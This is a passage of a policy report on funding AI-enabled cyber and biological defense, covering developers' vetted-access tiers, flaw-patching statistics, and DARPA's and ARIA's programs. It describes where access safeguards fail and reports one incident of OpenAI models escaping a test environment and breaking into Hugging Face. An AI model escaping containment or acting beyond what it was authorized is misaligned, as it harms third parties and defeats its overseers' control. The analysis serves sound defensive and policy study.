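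This is probably an overestimate for NATO alone, since 300 billion is the most it has used in a month and the price may include a discount. A free or subsidized service could cost OpenAI money in the short run, and much of its $1 billion commitment to cyberdefense may do the same. But the calculation covers only one customer, and OpenAI hopes to have many like it. No public figure shows how much of any frontier developer's revenue comes from defensive uses, so the size of this channel is unknown.

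Government customers may matter more to AI developers for the confidence they give investors than for the fees they pay. Bego's Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and others are pursuing contracts with defense ministries. Bego argues that if governments come to see AI companies as strategically important, they may come under pressure to support those companies in a downturn, and that very high spending on AI could then last longer. Such support could be worth far more to a developer than any fee for protecting a network.

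That argument covers all military and strategic demand, much of which is unrelated to protecting civilians. According to Bego, private investment in defense companies exceeded $48 billion in 2025, but large deals in AI and autonomous drones drove the total, and the figure doesn't show how much frontier developers received. Bego also describes a possible market correction in which attention moves from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones, and calls the paper's predictions speculative. A hospital's subscription to a fraud filter is a very small part of this demand, and the hospital might otherwise have bought one from another vendor.

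### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

The demand channel creates a possible conflict of interest for the OpenAI Foundation, because the foundation profits when OpenAI does. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. A 0.1% rise in OpenAI's value would add $130 million to a stake of that size, as much as the resilience grants that Zaremba announced. If those grants led thousands of hospitals and utilities to depend on OpenAI's models, the foundation might get back part of what it gave away.

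A funder that gains from AI growth has less reason to count faster AI progress as a downside, and nothing in Zaremba's account of the program suggests that the foundation does. The foundation can fairly reply that it is a charity and that a larger stake means more money for disease research and resilience. There is no evidence that the stake has influenced a particular grant, and some of the foundation's priorities, such as masks and air cleaning, don't increase OpenAI's sales.

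OpenAI has described several safeguards. The foundation appoints the company's board, and the foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that on safety and security questions the company's directors would put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. These safeguards cover how the company develops and releases AI, but not a grant that is safe in itself and also creates customers for OpenAI. The terms of SecureBio's grant come closer to addressing this problem. They protect SecureBio's independence by leaving it free to publish what it likes, but they don't limit what the foundation can gain.

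### How little anyone has measured

No published study appears to measure how much general capability has spread from defensive projects through any of the four channels. The MATS surveys come closest, but they record what people call their jobs, not what their work adds to AI. A researcher could estimate the spread of techniques by counting how often papers about stronger models cite safety or defense papers. But authors cite work they didn't need, and companies use methods without publishing, so the count could be too high or too low.

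A better study of how capability spreads through people would compare fellows with applicants the same program narrowly rejected, and follow both groups for several years using public employment records. If 12% of the fellows and 10% of the rejected applicants ended up in capabilities work, the program would account for only about two of the 12 percentage points. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 program and made about 120 offers, so it has plenty of people to compare.

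### Terms a funder could set

For techniques, the funder could require general benchmark scores before and after training, and agree in advance on what happens if the scores rise sharply. The team might still publish its finished fraud detector and how well it works, but hold back a new training method until someone outside the project has reviewed it. The drawback is that other defenders can't use the method until it is released.

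Grant terms can do less about where people go to work. Forbidding engineers to join an AI company would be unfair to them, and California law voids most such agreements. The funder could instead pay for longer contracts, so that good people have less reason to leave. It could also ask the grantee to record where everyone works one, three and five years later. The records should list safety jobs at frontier developers separately from jobs elsewhere.

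The FrontierMath case suggests several terms for tools:

- The grantee owns the test problems and keeps the solutions from every AI developer.
- Any developer that gets access agrees in writing not to train on the problems or use the scores to choose between training methods.
- Contributors learn who is paying, and who will see their work, before they start.

To limit demand for frontier models, the funder could give cash rather than credits for one company's models, and ask the team to try a cheaper open-weight model on a sample of the work before buying access to a frontier one. If the cheaper model catches nearly as many fraudulent emails, the hospital saves money and the frontier developer gets no revenue from the project. A foundation that owns part of an AI company could let people with no financial interest in the company decide on grants likely to pay for the company's products. It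 could also publish how much its grantees spend on those products each year.

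## Tools released only to vetted defenders

Grant terms bind only the team that accepts them, so a company that already owns a model able to break into other people's software has to decide for itself who may use it. Anthropic and OpenAI now check customers' identities and purposes before providing their strongest security tools. If the checks work, defenders get a capability that attackers lack, at least for a while.

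### Choosing who gets access

Policy researchers call this strategy differential access, and distinguish three degrees of it.

| Approach | When it suits | Who gets the capability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The capability is low-risk, or open models already match it | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers get it too |
| Manage access | The risk is moderate to high | Defenders who pass checks, in tiers | Slow and complicated to run |
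| Deny by default | The model could give a small group the hacking power of a state | A handful of defenders under close watch | Most defenders go without |

A developer starts by testing the model and rating its skill at each kind of cyber work on UK AISI's scale, which runs from 0 (none) through 4 (an expert) to 6 (a well-funded state). The model's overall rating is its highest one, so a model that scores 2 at analyzing malicious software and 5 at exploiting flaws counts as a 5. The developer also has to allow for what customers could add, because fine-tuning a model or connecting it to better tools can raise its level cheaply.

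The developer then decides what it wants to protect and which defenders could help. It considers how securely and competently they would use the tool, and how much depends on them. A company that makes an operating system rates highly on both. A small water utility is very important to its customers but may have nobody who can run the tool or keep the account secure.

If the hypothetical flaw-finding model scored a 5, its developer might protect hospitals by giving access to the companies that write their software. One repair by such a company protects every hospital that installs it, and the company probably has programmers who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. Alternatively, the developer could keep the model to itself, use it to attack the software on request, and send the owner a list of findings.

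Even the strictest approach is meant to help some defenders. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, attackers may still steal it or build something similar, and defenders will have had no chance to prepare.

### Restricting a capability and not creating it

In the earlier formula for net benefit, vetting can reduce *a*, the help a project gives to attackers. It doesn't reduce *g*, because what a developer learns from training a model doesn't depend on how many customers use it.

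Restricting a tool to vetted defenders also leaves the capability in existence. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new security model beats GPT-6 Astra, its general flagship model, on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Those extra skills didn't exist until OpenAI trained the model, and anyone who stole its parameters would have all of them. Someone who stole a model that had never learned about viruses would still have to teach it about them.

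When a grant only buys access to an existing model, vetting users addresses most of the risk. If a foundation instead pays a team to train a model that is better at finding flaws, vetting works only if the team keeps the model secure and continues to restrict who can use it.

Decisions about who gets access can change quickly. Anthropic started Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software, in April 2026 with about 50 participants. In June it admitted 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organizations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By October, individual researchers could apply for more limited access to the same family of models. A funder who had approved the tool because only about 50 organizations could use it would have had to reassess it within two months.

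### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total have so far been rated high or critical severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate would be too high if the partners who answered had more to report than the others.

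Outsiders can't tell how many of the 129,000 the partners have fixed. Companies often repair their own products quietly, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that these repairs don't appear in Anthropic's public records. Some individual reports are encouraging. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

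Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software and what happened next. Coopersmith (2026) copied down the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, allowing a comparison.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
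| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

"Patched" means that the maintainers have released a fix, but many users may not have installed it. The 5,087 reports came from 37,966 candidates, most of which no outside expert has reviewed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, far fewer than 629. KIberblick found that VulnCheck had counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. The larger number is probably the better estimate of how much software has a fix available. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a commercial interest in the count.

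In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier objected to having to trust a company that withheld the details. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash, a string of characters computed from a finding's details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details haven't changed. The hash can't show that a finding was important.

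VulnCheck also counted 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. It concludes that the findings are underwhelming, but a program that fixed dangerous flaws before attackers found them would produce the same number.

### The work after discovery

Anthropic says that people's capacity to check reports and write fixes now limits the program more than the model's ability to find flaws. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. It now sends many reports without an independent check, sometimes because maintainers have asked for everything. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that check.

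This moves the checking of reports to people who are often volunteers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 45 reports by early November. He had analyzed 34, found that 19 described no vulnerability, and confirmed six as low-severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). According to KIberblick, the curl project received so many reports from all sources that since October 26 it has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws as soon as the maintainer does, even if the person who found them was vetted.

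A European review had much better results. The EU's cyber agency ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, used frontier models to examine 27 software projects. OpenAI reports that maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84. That figure covers several models, not just OpenAI's.

Checking findings before reporting them may explain much of the difference. KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws and verifies every finding before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The program is tiny and the fix rate is self-reported, but Anthropic's reviewers have also confirmed most of what they examined, judging 94.2% of 6,376 candidates to be real flaws. That share includes some flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix.

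Flaws also get fixed faster when the people who find them own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, its users patched over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software, using the generally available Claude Opus 4.7. Over a longer period, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's program. A funder who wants fewer holes in open-source software might therefore do more good by paying people to review and fix flaws, which would add almost nothing to offensive capability, than by getting more defenders access to a restricted model.

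### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older program for security professionals. The merged program has three tiers, each with fewer safeguards than the one before. The last column of the table shows how many of 50 cyber benchmark tasks the safeguards blocked on Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Hacker News. The eligibility rules come from CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and an Anthropic help page.

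| Tier | Who can get it | Permitted work | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any customer | Ordinary use | 50 |
| Defense | Individuals and organizations | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | 46 |
| Red Team | Organizations only | The above, plus authorized attacks on a client's systems | 0 |
| Specialized | A few organizations that Anthropic vets with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and payments between banks | No figure given |

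The model completed 34 of the 50 tasks in the Red Team tier, the same number as with no safeguards. On tasks like these, nothing in the model stops a Red Team customer from misusing it, so safety depends on choosing customers well and monitoring what they do. In the Defense tier, safety still depends mostly on the safeguards. A funder who hears that a tool is "available only to vetted users" needs to know which of these arrangements applies.

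OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers. Blue covers a broad range of defensive work, and Red covers more closely supervised work such as penetration testing, in which a hired team breaks into a client's systems to show what an intruder could reach. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* reports that sixteen approved companies, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, also use the models on behalf of clients, who receive only the results. This limits the number of accounts OpenAI has to watch. But safeguards vary by contract, so one client's work may have logging and human oversight that another's lacks.

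OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 and offered it first to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI said the model had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and developed exploits (working attacks) for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The software's maintainers had patched all of these flaws before the announcement. This is a much better patching record than Glasswing's for open-source software, though OpenAI chose which examples to present.

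### How long the advantage lasts

Vetting keeps attackers out only until they can get an equally capable model elsewhere, such as one with published parameters. The UK AISI comparison mentioned earlier put a leading open-weight model about five months behind on cyber skills. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models in general are seven months behind American ones.

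Suppose defenders get a new model today, and attackers can download an equally capable one in five months (152 days) or seven (213 days). A flaw is harmless by then only if defenders have found it, reported it, written a patch and installed it. The table subtracts the time the last three steps take from each lag to show how many days remain for finding the flaw.

| | Fast | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
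| Checking and reporting | 7 | 30 | 60 |
| Writing the patch | 14 | 14 | 90 |
| Installing it | 27 | 61 | 61 |
| Total days | 48 | 105 | 211 |
| Days left to find the flaw, five-month lag | 104 | 47 | None |
| Days left to find the flaw, seven-month lag | 165 | 108 | 2 |

The times for checking are invented. Fourteen days is Anthropic's average for patching a serious flaw, and 90 days is the usual deadline after which whoever found a flaw publishes it. The installation times are stand-ins from Infosecurity Magazine's *Organizations Found to Address Only 21% of GenAI-Related Vulnerabilities*, which reports that small companies took 27 days to resolve serious problems found in penetration tests and large ones took 61. Many of those problems could not be fixed by a supplier's patch. Large companies also never resolved 40% of them, and a longer lag does not help when a problem is never fixed.

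With a five-month lag, the typical flaw is safe only if defenders find it in the first seven weeks. A seven-month lag more than doubles the time they have to find it. In the slow case, a five-month restriction gives no protection against the typical flaw.

By convention, whoever finds a vulnerability publishes the details about 45 days after a patch appears. A large company that takes 61 days to install the patch will therefore run software with a publicly documented flaw for about 16 days. Updating faster would help that company more than a stricter access list would.

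The table also leaves out the time most flaws spend waiting in a queue. In the 164 days between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched 532 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, or 3.2 a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. That left 4,458 reports with no known patch on November 2. If Anthropic sent no more, clearing them at 3.2 a day would take nearly four years, or almost two if half turned out to be false or too trivial to fix. Both periods are longer than a lag of five or seven months.

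Maintainers will presumably fix the worst flaws first, so the backlog of unpatched flaws is less dangerous than its length suggests. But by May they had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said then that most of the reports were recent and that it was probably unaware of some patches.

Defenders also get a new lead each time a developer releases a better model to them first. IAPS cites a UK government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. If that continued, an attacker who relied on models five months old would always have a bit less than half the capability of a defender with the newest one. This lead is useful for monitoring networks, where a better tool helps every day. It is less useful for protecting old software, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't repaired, and last year's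 model may be good enough to find it.

### Access limits in biology

In computer security, limiting access to a tool gives defenders time to patch vulnerabilities, and each patch permanently removes something an attacker could have used. Biology has no equivalent, since nobody can make the human body immune to a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, only to selected users. If a comparable open model appears in seven months, the restriction will have kept GPT-Rosalind's help with laboratory protocols from would-be attackers for that long. Whether anyone is safer afterward depends on what the selected users did in the meantime. A faster test for new outbreaks would still protect people once comparable models were widely available, but a paper on how well the model reasons about proteins would not.

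Biological defenses also take longer to put in place. A maintainer can release a software patch in two weeks, but a vaccine has to pass clinical trials, and fitting air filters in thousands of schools takes years. A few months' head start therefore helps defenders less in biology, unless developers can extend it by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of open models, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do with their data filter. However, a biological tier could probably block more without getting in its users' way, because biologists who make medicines or detect outbreaks rarely need help with the most dangerous tasks, while penetration testers need to break into systems every day.

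### Stolen accounts and wrong decisions

Approved defenders become targets, because criminals who can't pass the checks may try to take over their accounts. If each organization independently has a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 50 organizations and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, and the real figure may be lower for security companies, but each added organization increases the overall risk.

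A stolen account is much less serious than stolen parameters because the developer can notice unusual requests and close the account, leaving the thief with only what he has already obtained. OpenAI has tightened identity and account checks for GPT-6 Cyber, and the model checks in with the company more often when a user requests something high-risk.

Even without any theft, vetting will also admit some criminals and reject some honest defenders. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are criminals. A process that correctly judges 95% of each group admits five criminals and rejects 495 honest defenders. A stricter process might admit only one criminal but reject 2,000 defenders. The better choice depends on what the tier allows. Five criminals in Anthropic's Defense tier would find most attack tasks blocked, while five in the Red Team tier would have the model's full abilities until someone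 noticed.

Identity checks do little to predict how a person will later behave. An honest company can hire someone who misuses the tool, and a penetration tester can use it both on a client's network and on one they have no permission to test. Daybreak's partners agree with each client on which systems they may test. Such an agreement can prevent misuse only if someone compares it with what the tester did.

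Vetting users also doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No criminal user was involved. Johnson reports that OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of that incident to teach it not to touch anything the user hasn't authorized. The company says the model stays in scope better than earlier ones did, but that claim rests on its internal tests.

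### Defenders who don't get in

The organizations that most need help are often the least likely to qualify for it. In the penetration-test data, utilities, hospitals and manufacturers had the highest rates of unresolved problems and were among the slowest to fix them. A rule that favors competent, well-secured applicants will tend to pass them over, and attackers may turn to them as better-defended targets become harder to breach.

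Developers have tried to reach some defenders indirectly. An executive at Sophos, one of OpenAI's approved partners, says the arrangement serves "organizations unable to deploy these models on their own." Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and said the company would put the model inside other companies' defensive products. Open-source maintainers can also apply for the Defense tier.

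These measures help, but a hospital that can't afford Sophos or IBM gets nothing from those companies' access to the model. A hospital also gains little from a list of findings if it has nobody to act on them. A foundation could pay an approved company to test a group of poor hospitals, and then pay for the repairs. This would give no one else access to the model, and the money would probably do more for defense than if it were spent on a bank, which would have paid for testing anyway.

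### Leaving the decision to developers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. The company that grants access can therefore decide which security firms prosper. It may decide fairly, but it also sells its own security tools, and rejected applicants have no independent body to appeal to unless the company creates one.

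The developer can also change the terms. In autumn 2026, OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue users that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared that they would be training their own competitor, but those who had built their work around the tool had little choice but to wait for an explanation. OpenAI later said that users could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent misuse.

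Developers also judge when a restriction is no longer needed. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos. That was candid and against its commercial interest. But Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough, and it would earn more from a general release.

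Anthropic vets users of its top tier jointly with the US government. This may catch foreign spies or front companies that a private firm would miss. It also gives one government a say over who can use the strongest defensive tools, which will worry defenders in countries that fall out with the US and anyone who shares Buterin's concern about central authorities.

A funder can make a grant less dependent on one company's choices, even though it can't settle who ought to hold this power. If it pays a team to train a restricted tool, it can use the agreement to name who approves users, require an outside review before the team admits a new class of users, and specify what happens to the parameters if the team is sold or closes. If it pays for access to someone else's tool, it can ask the grantee to keep its findings, tests and repairs in a form that works with another model.

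## Two public programs put through every test

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest security tools, but a funder can instead publish everything, as the US government did with the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, which now funds security software backed by mathematical proofs and will publish much of the work. Both funders have released enough detail to apply all seven tests to their programs.

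### The task and the systems

DARPA ran the challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart in health research. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the final using the teams' code and the organizers' records. Some of these researchers competed in it and others helped run it, so they know it well but have a stake in it.

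For about 143 hours, the organizers sent each system copies of real open-source programs written in C or Java. The systems had to work without human help. The programs contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organizers had planted. A system earned one or two points for an input that made a program fail, and three to six for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working. It also earned points for correctly judging whether another tool's warning was right, and for grouping its findings about the same flaw. Late answers earned less, and a high share of wrong answers reduced the score.

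Every finalist used fuzzers, which try unusual inputs quickly but don't take into account what the program does. If a program reads PDF files, random changes rarely produce anything it will accept. Six teams therefore had a language model read the code and write short scripts that generated plausible inputs, which the fuzzers then varied. In five of the systems, a model also tried to write an input that would trigger a specific flaw, usually after code-analysis tools had helped pick out suspicious parts of the code. These systems also gave their failed attempts to the fuzzers, because a near miss might need only a small change.

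To repair a flaw, a model read the crash report and the surrounding code and proposed a patch. Each system then rebuilt the program and checked that the original input no longer caused a crash. Six of the seven systems also ran the program's own tests. If the patch failed, the model tried again.

### Flaws, patches and costs

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams' systems had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these when it announced the winners, but Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the teams patched 12.

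DARPA says each completed task cost about $152. A task could be an input, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a group of linked findings, so a single flaw could produce many completed tasks across seven teams. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. The figure per flaw overstates what one good system would cost, because seven teams were looking for the same flaws, but it also leaves out salaries and two years of development.

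Automatic checks miss some of the errors in patches that models write. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, an input that triggered each flaw and asked it for a patch. Fifty-three patches passed the automatic checks, but experts rejected 20 of them. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The two highest-placed finalists did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Two other finalists submitted bursts of bad patches, and fewer than a third of their patches were right.

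### What the language models contributed

The teams spent $82,000 on language models, a little under a quarter of the $359,000. About 94% of that $82,000 went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest to Google and xAI. Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only one used its model in the final.

No one has measured how much each component contributed. That would require moving every team's techniques onto one platform and removing them one at a time, which Zhang and colleagues considered too expensive. Instead, they ran ordinary fuzzers, without any language model, on the same flaws in a laboratory.

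| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Fuzzers alone could find | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the finalists' systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fuzzers alone could therefore find three quarters of the flaws in C but only about a sixth of those in Java, where inputs often have to follow more complicated rules. The fuzzers had some advantage in this comparison because they didn't have to manage dozens of programs at once. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the extra 22 to language models. Fifteen of those were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the program. An attacker can get the same hint from the changes that open-source projects publish.

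The teams differed in how much they needed the older methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes a member of Theori, which came third, as saying the team's system would still work without its non-AI part. All seven teams relied on language models to write patches.

The final scores are a poor measure of the value of any of these techniques. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working while others broke down. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

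### The systems after the competition

DARPA (2024) announced a year before the final that only finalists who agreed to publish their systems could compete for the prizes. DARPA also promised to release the challenges and other competition data. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, adds that the finalists get support to commercialize their work.

DARPA and ARPA-H then offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026, when the offer ended, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. They earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw.

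Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the systems. Theori sells its system commercially but has signed agreements with "fewer than five" such operators. Some operators think their own security staff are enough, and others can't get permission. The greatest success so far is a project by Trail of Bits, which came second, and the US health department to find flaws in medical devices. Cost is also an obstacle, because the systems in the final ran on large rented clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, and a small team of maintainers needs something cheap that runs on one machine.

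### Safeguarded AI's first plan

Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) quotes Kathleen Fisher, then at DARPA and now head of ARIA, as saying the competition had changed people's understanding of what automatic repair could do. Fisher also led DARPA's HACMS project, in which formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

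ARIA published its first plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. The £59 million program set out to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs, according to ARIA (2025). For example, if an AI system will control part of a power grid, experts first write a mathematical model of the grid and set a limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI system then proposes a controller, with a proof that it stays within the limit, and a small program checks the proof. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such checks, which it called gatekeepers.

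The plan included one £18 million grant for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning. Applications closed on October 1, 2025, but ARIA canceled the grant before choosing a winner. David Dalrymple, who directed the program at the time, said in an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the grant would pay for would soon arrive without it. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants.

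ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, adds in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also turned to cybersecurity and dropped its next round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks.

### The 2026 call for proven software

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals issued in May, offers £20 million for security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. Suggested targets include a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to control remote computers, and a proof checker that has itself been proved sound. Small teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for an independent team to attack the result, and one for review. By October 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page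 listed eight funded cybersecurity projects.

This schedule is realistic only if AI does much of the work. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 operating system kernel took about 27 person-years. At that rate, four people would verify about 160 lines in six weeks. The call therefore requires AI to be a "load-bearing part of the workflow", and says proposals that don't make AI central are unlikely to succeed.

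Even perfect proofs would leave many attacks possible, including those that deceive people or tamper with suppliers. ARIA cites an estimate that all other attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The proofs also depend on correct specifications and assumptions, which is one reason the program has an attacking team.

### The seven tests in order

Both programs fail the narrow-model test because they rely on general models. The failure is mostly harmless, since other companies trained those models. The one fine-tuned model in the AI Cyber Challenge final only helped a system find relevant code. ARIA's canceled grant was more concerning because it would have paid for new machine-learning abilities. Yet it might have passed the test, since ARIA described the planned systems as specialized.

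They also fail the test on defender data. The competition used public code, and ARIA requires its teams to publish their specifications and proofs. DARPA's organizers do withhold the inputs that trigger real, unfixed flaws, but only until a fix appears or the usual 90-day deadline passes, so the defenders' advantage is temporary.

The removal test, which measures how much protection remains without the AI, gives a mixed result for the AI Cyber Challenge. A correct patch keeps working after the model that wrote it is removed, but without the model, the system that produced the patch would find far fewer flaws in Java code and write no patches. ARIA's finished software passes easily, because an SSH server with a machine-checked proof is an ordinary program that runs without AI.

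The competition's systems generate both patches and inputs that make programs fail, so they fail the test that favors verifiers over generators. ARIA's proof tools pass it in theory because their core is a checker. But Dalrymple says frontier developers are "eager for new, challenging tasks to train the next generation of models", and ARIA will publish its toolkit so that these developers can use it to improve formal reasoning. He also says a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of test cases. Ammann wants the checker to run close to the language model so that proposals and checks alternate quickly. Speed and resistance to cheating make the checker a good tool for defenders, but they also make it a good reward signal.

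Nobody knows either program's counterfactual effect on capability. By the earlier proportional method, the competition's $29.5 million in prizes equals about 21 minutes of a year's frontier spending. Ordinary fuzzers and a general coding agent could already do about half of the tasks, which suggests that the published systems added only moderately to what a skilled attacker could do, though they gave less skilled attackers a ready-made system. ARIA could affect general capability more than one more mathematics checker would, because it aims to cover power grids, microchips and other systems where developers have fewer automatic checks.

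Both programs fail the spillover test because their work is meant to be reused by others. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from one finalist, introduces a public leaderboard, built from competition data, that ranks language models on finding and patching flaws. A leaderboard helps defenders choose a model, but it also gives developers a score to improve. Demand is a smaller concern. Model companies donated credits to the competition, so it brought them little revenue. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle, and some of that will presumably go to frontier developers.

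Neither program vets its users. ARIA's teams keep ownership of the software they build and can restrict it, but the toolkit, specifications and proofs are open. The canceled grant would have required its recipient to meet strong security standards.

| Test | AI Cyber Challenge | Safeguarded AI | Could the funder have known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Defender data | Fail | Fail | Yes |
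| Load-bearing part is not AI | Pass for patches, fail for the systems | Pass for finished software | Partly |
| Verifier rather than generator | Fail | Pass for the proof tools | Yes |
| Small counterfactual effect on capability | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Few spillovers | Fail | Fail | The plan to publish, but not its effects |
| Vetted access | Fail | Fail | Yes |

### Proven software and the tools behind it

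The tests give different results for ARIA's program because they apply to different parts of it. A formally verified SSH server would protect millions of computers and give attackers almost no help. The tools that helped verify it could also be used to train a model to reason better, and that model might be useful for much besides security.

Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", because models that are better at proofs make ARIA's tools more valuable. A funder who fears faster AI progress would disagree, and the call's selection criteria for these teams don't address that concern. One criterion is that applicants identify major ethical, legal or regulatory risks. An applicant might mention general capability there, but the wording doesn't call for it.

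ARIA could keep most of the security benefit while publishing less training material. Outsiders need only the specification and the final proof to check a team's claim, but Ammann wants the toolkit to store failed attempts as well as successful ones. A record of thousands of attempts, each with the checker's response, could be more useful for training than the finished proof. ARIA could leave those records with the teams instead of publishing them, but other defenders would then have to repeat some of the same mistakes, and a developer could still generate its own attempts with the open toolkit.

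### Open release for poor defenders and attackers

DARPA's choice to publish conflicts with the vetted-access test. A rural hospital's software supplier or a volunteer maintainer might never qualify for a restricted model, but either can download the finalists' systems for free, and so can a criminal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt the systems to generate attacks automatically, but reply that the systems also repair flaws, and that defenders benefit if they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. That benefit depends on speed, and a criminal can save time by skipping the patching.

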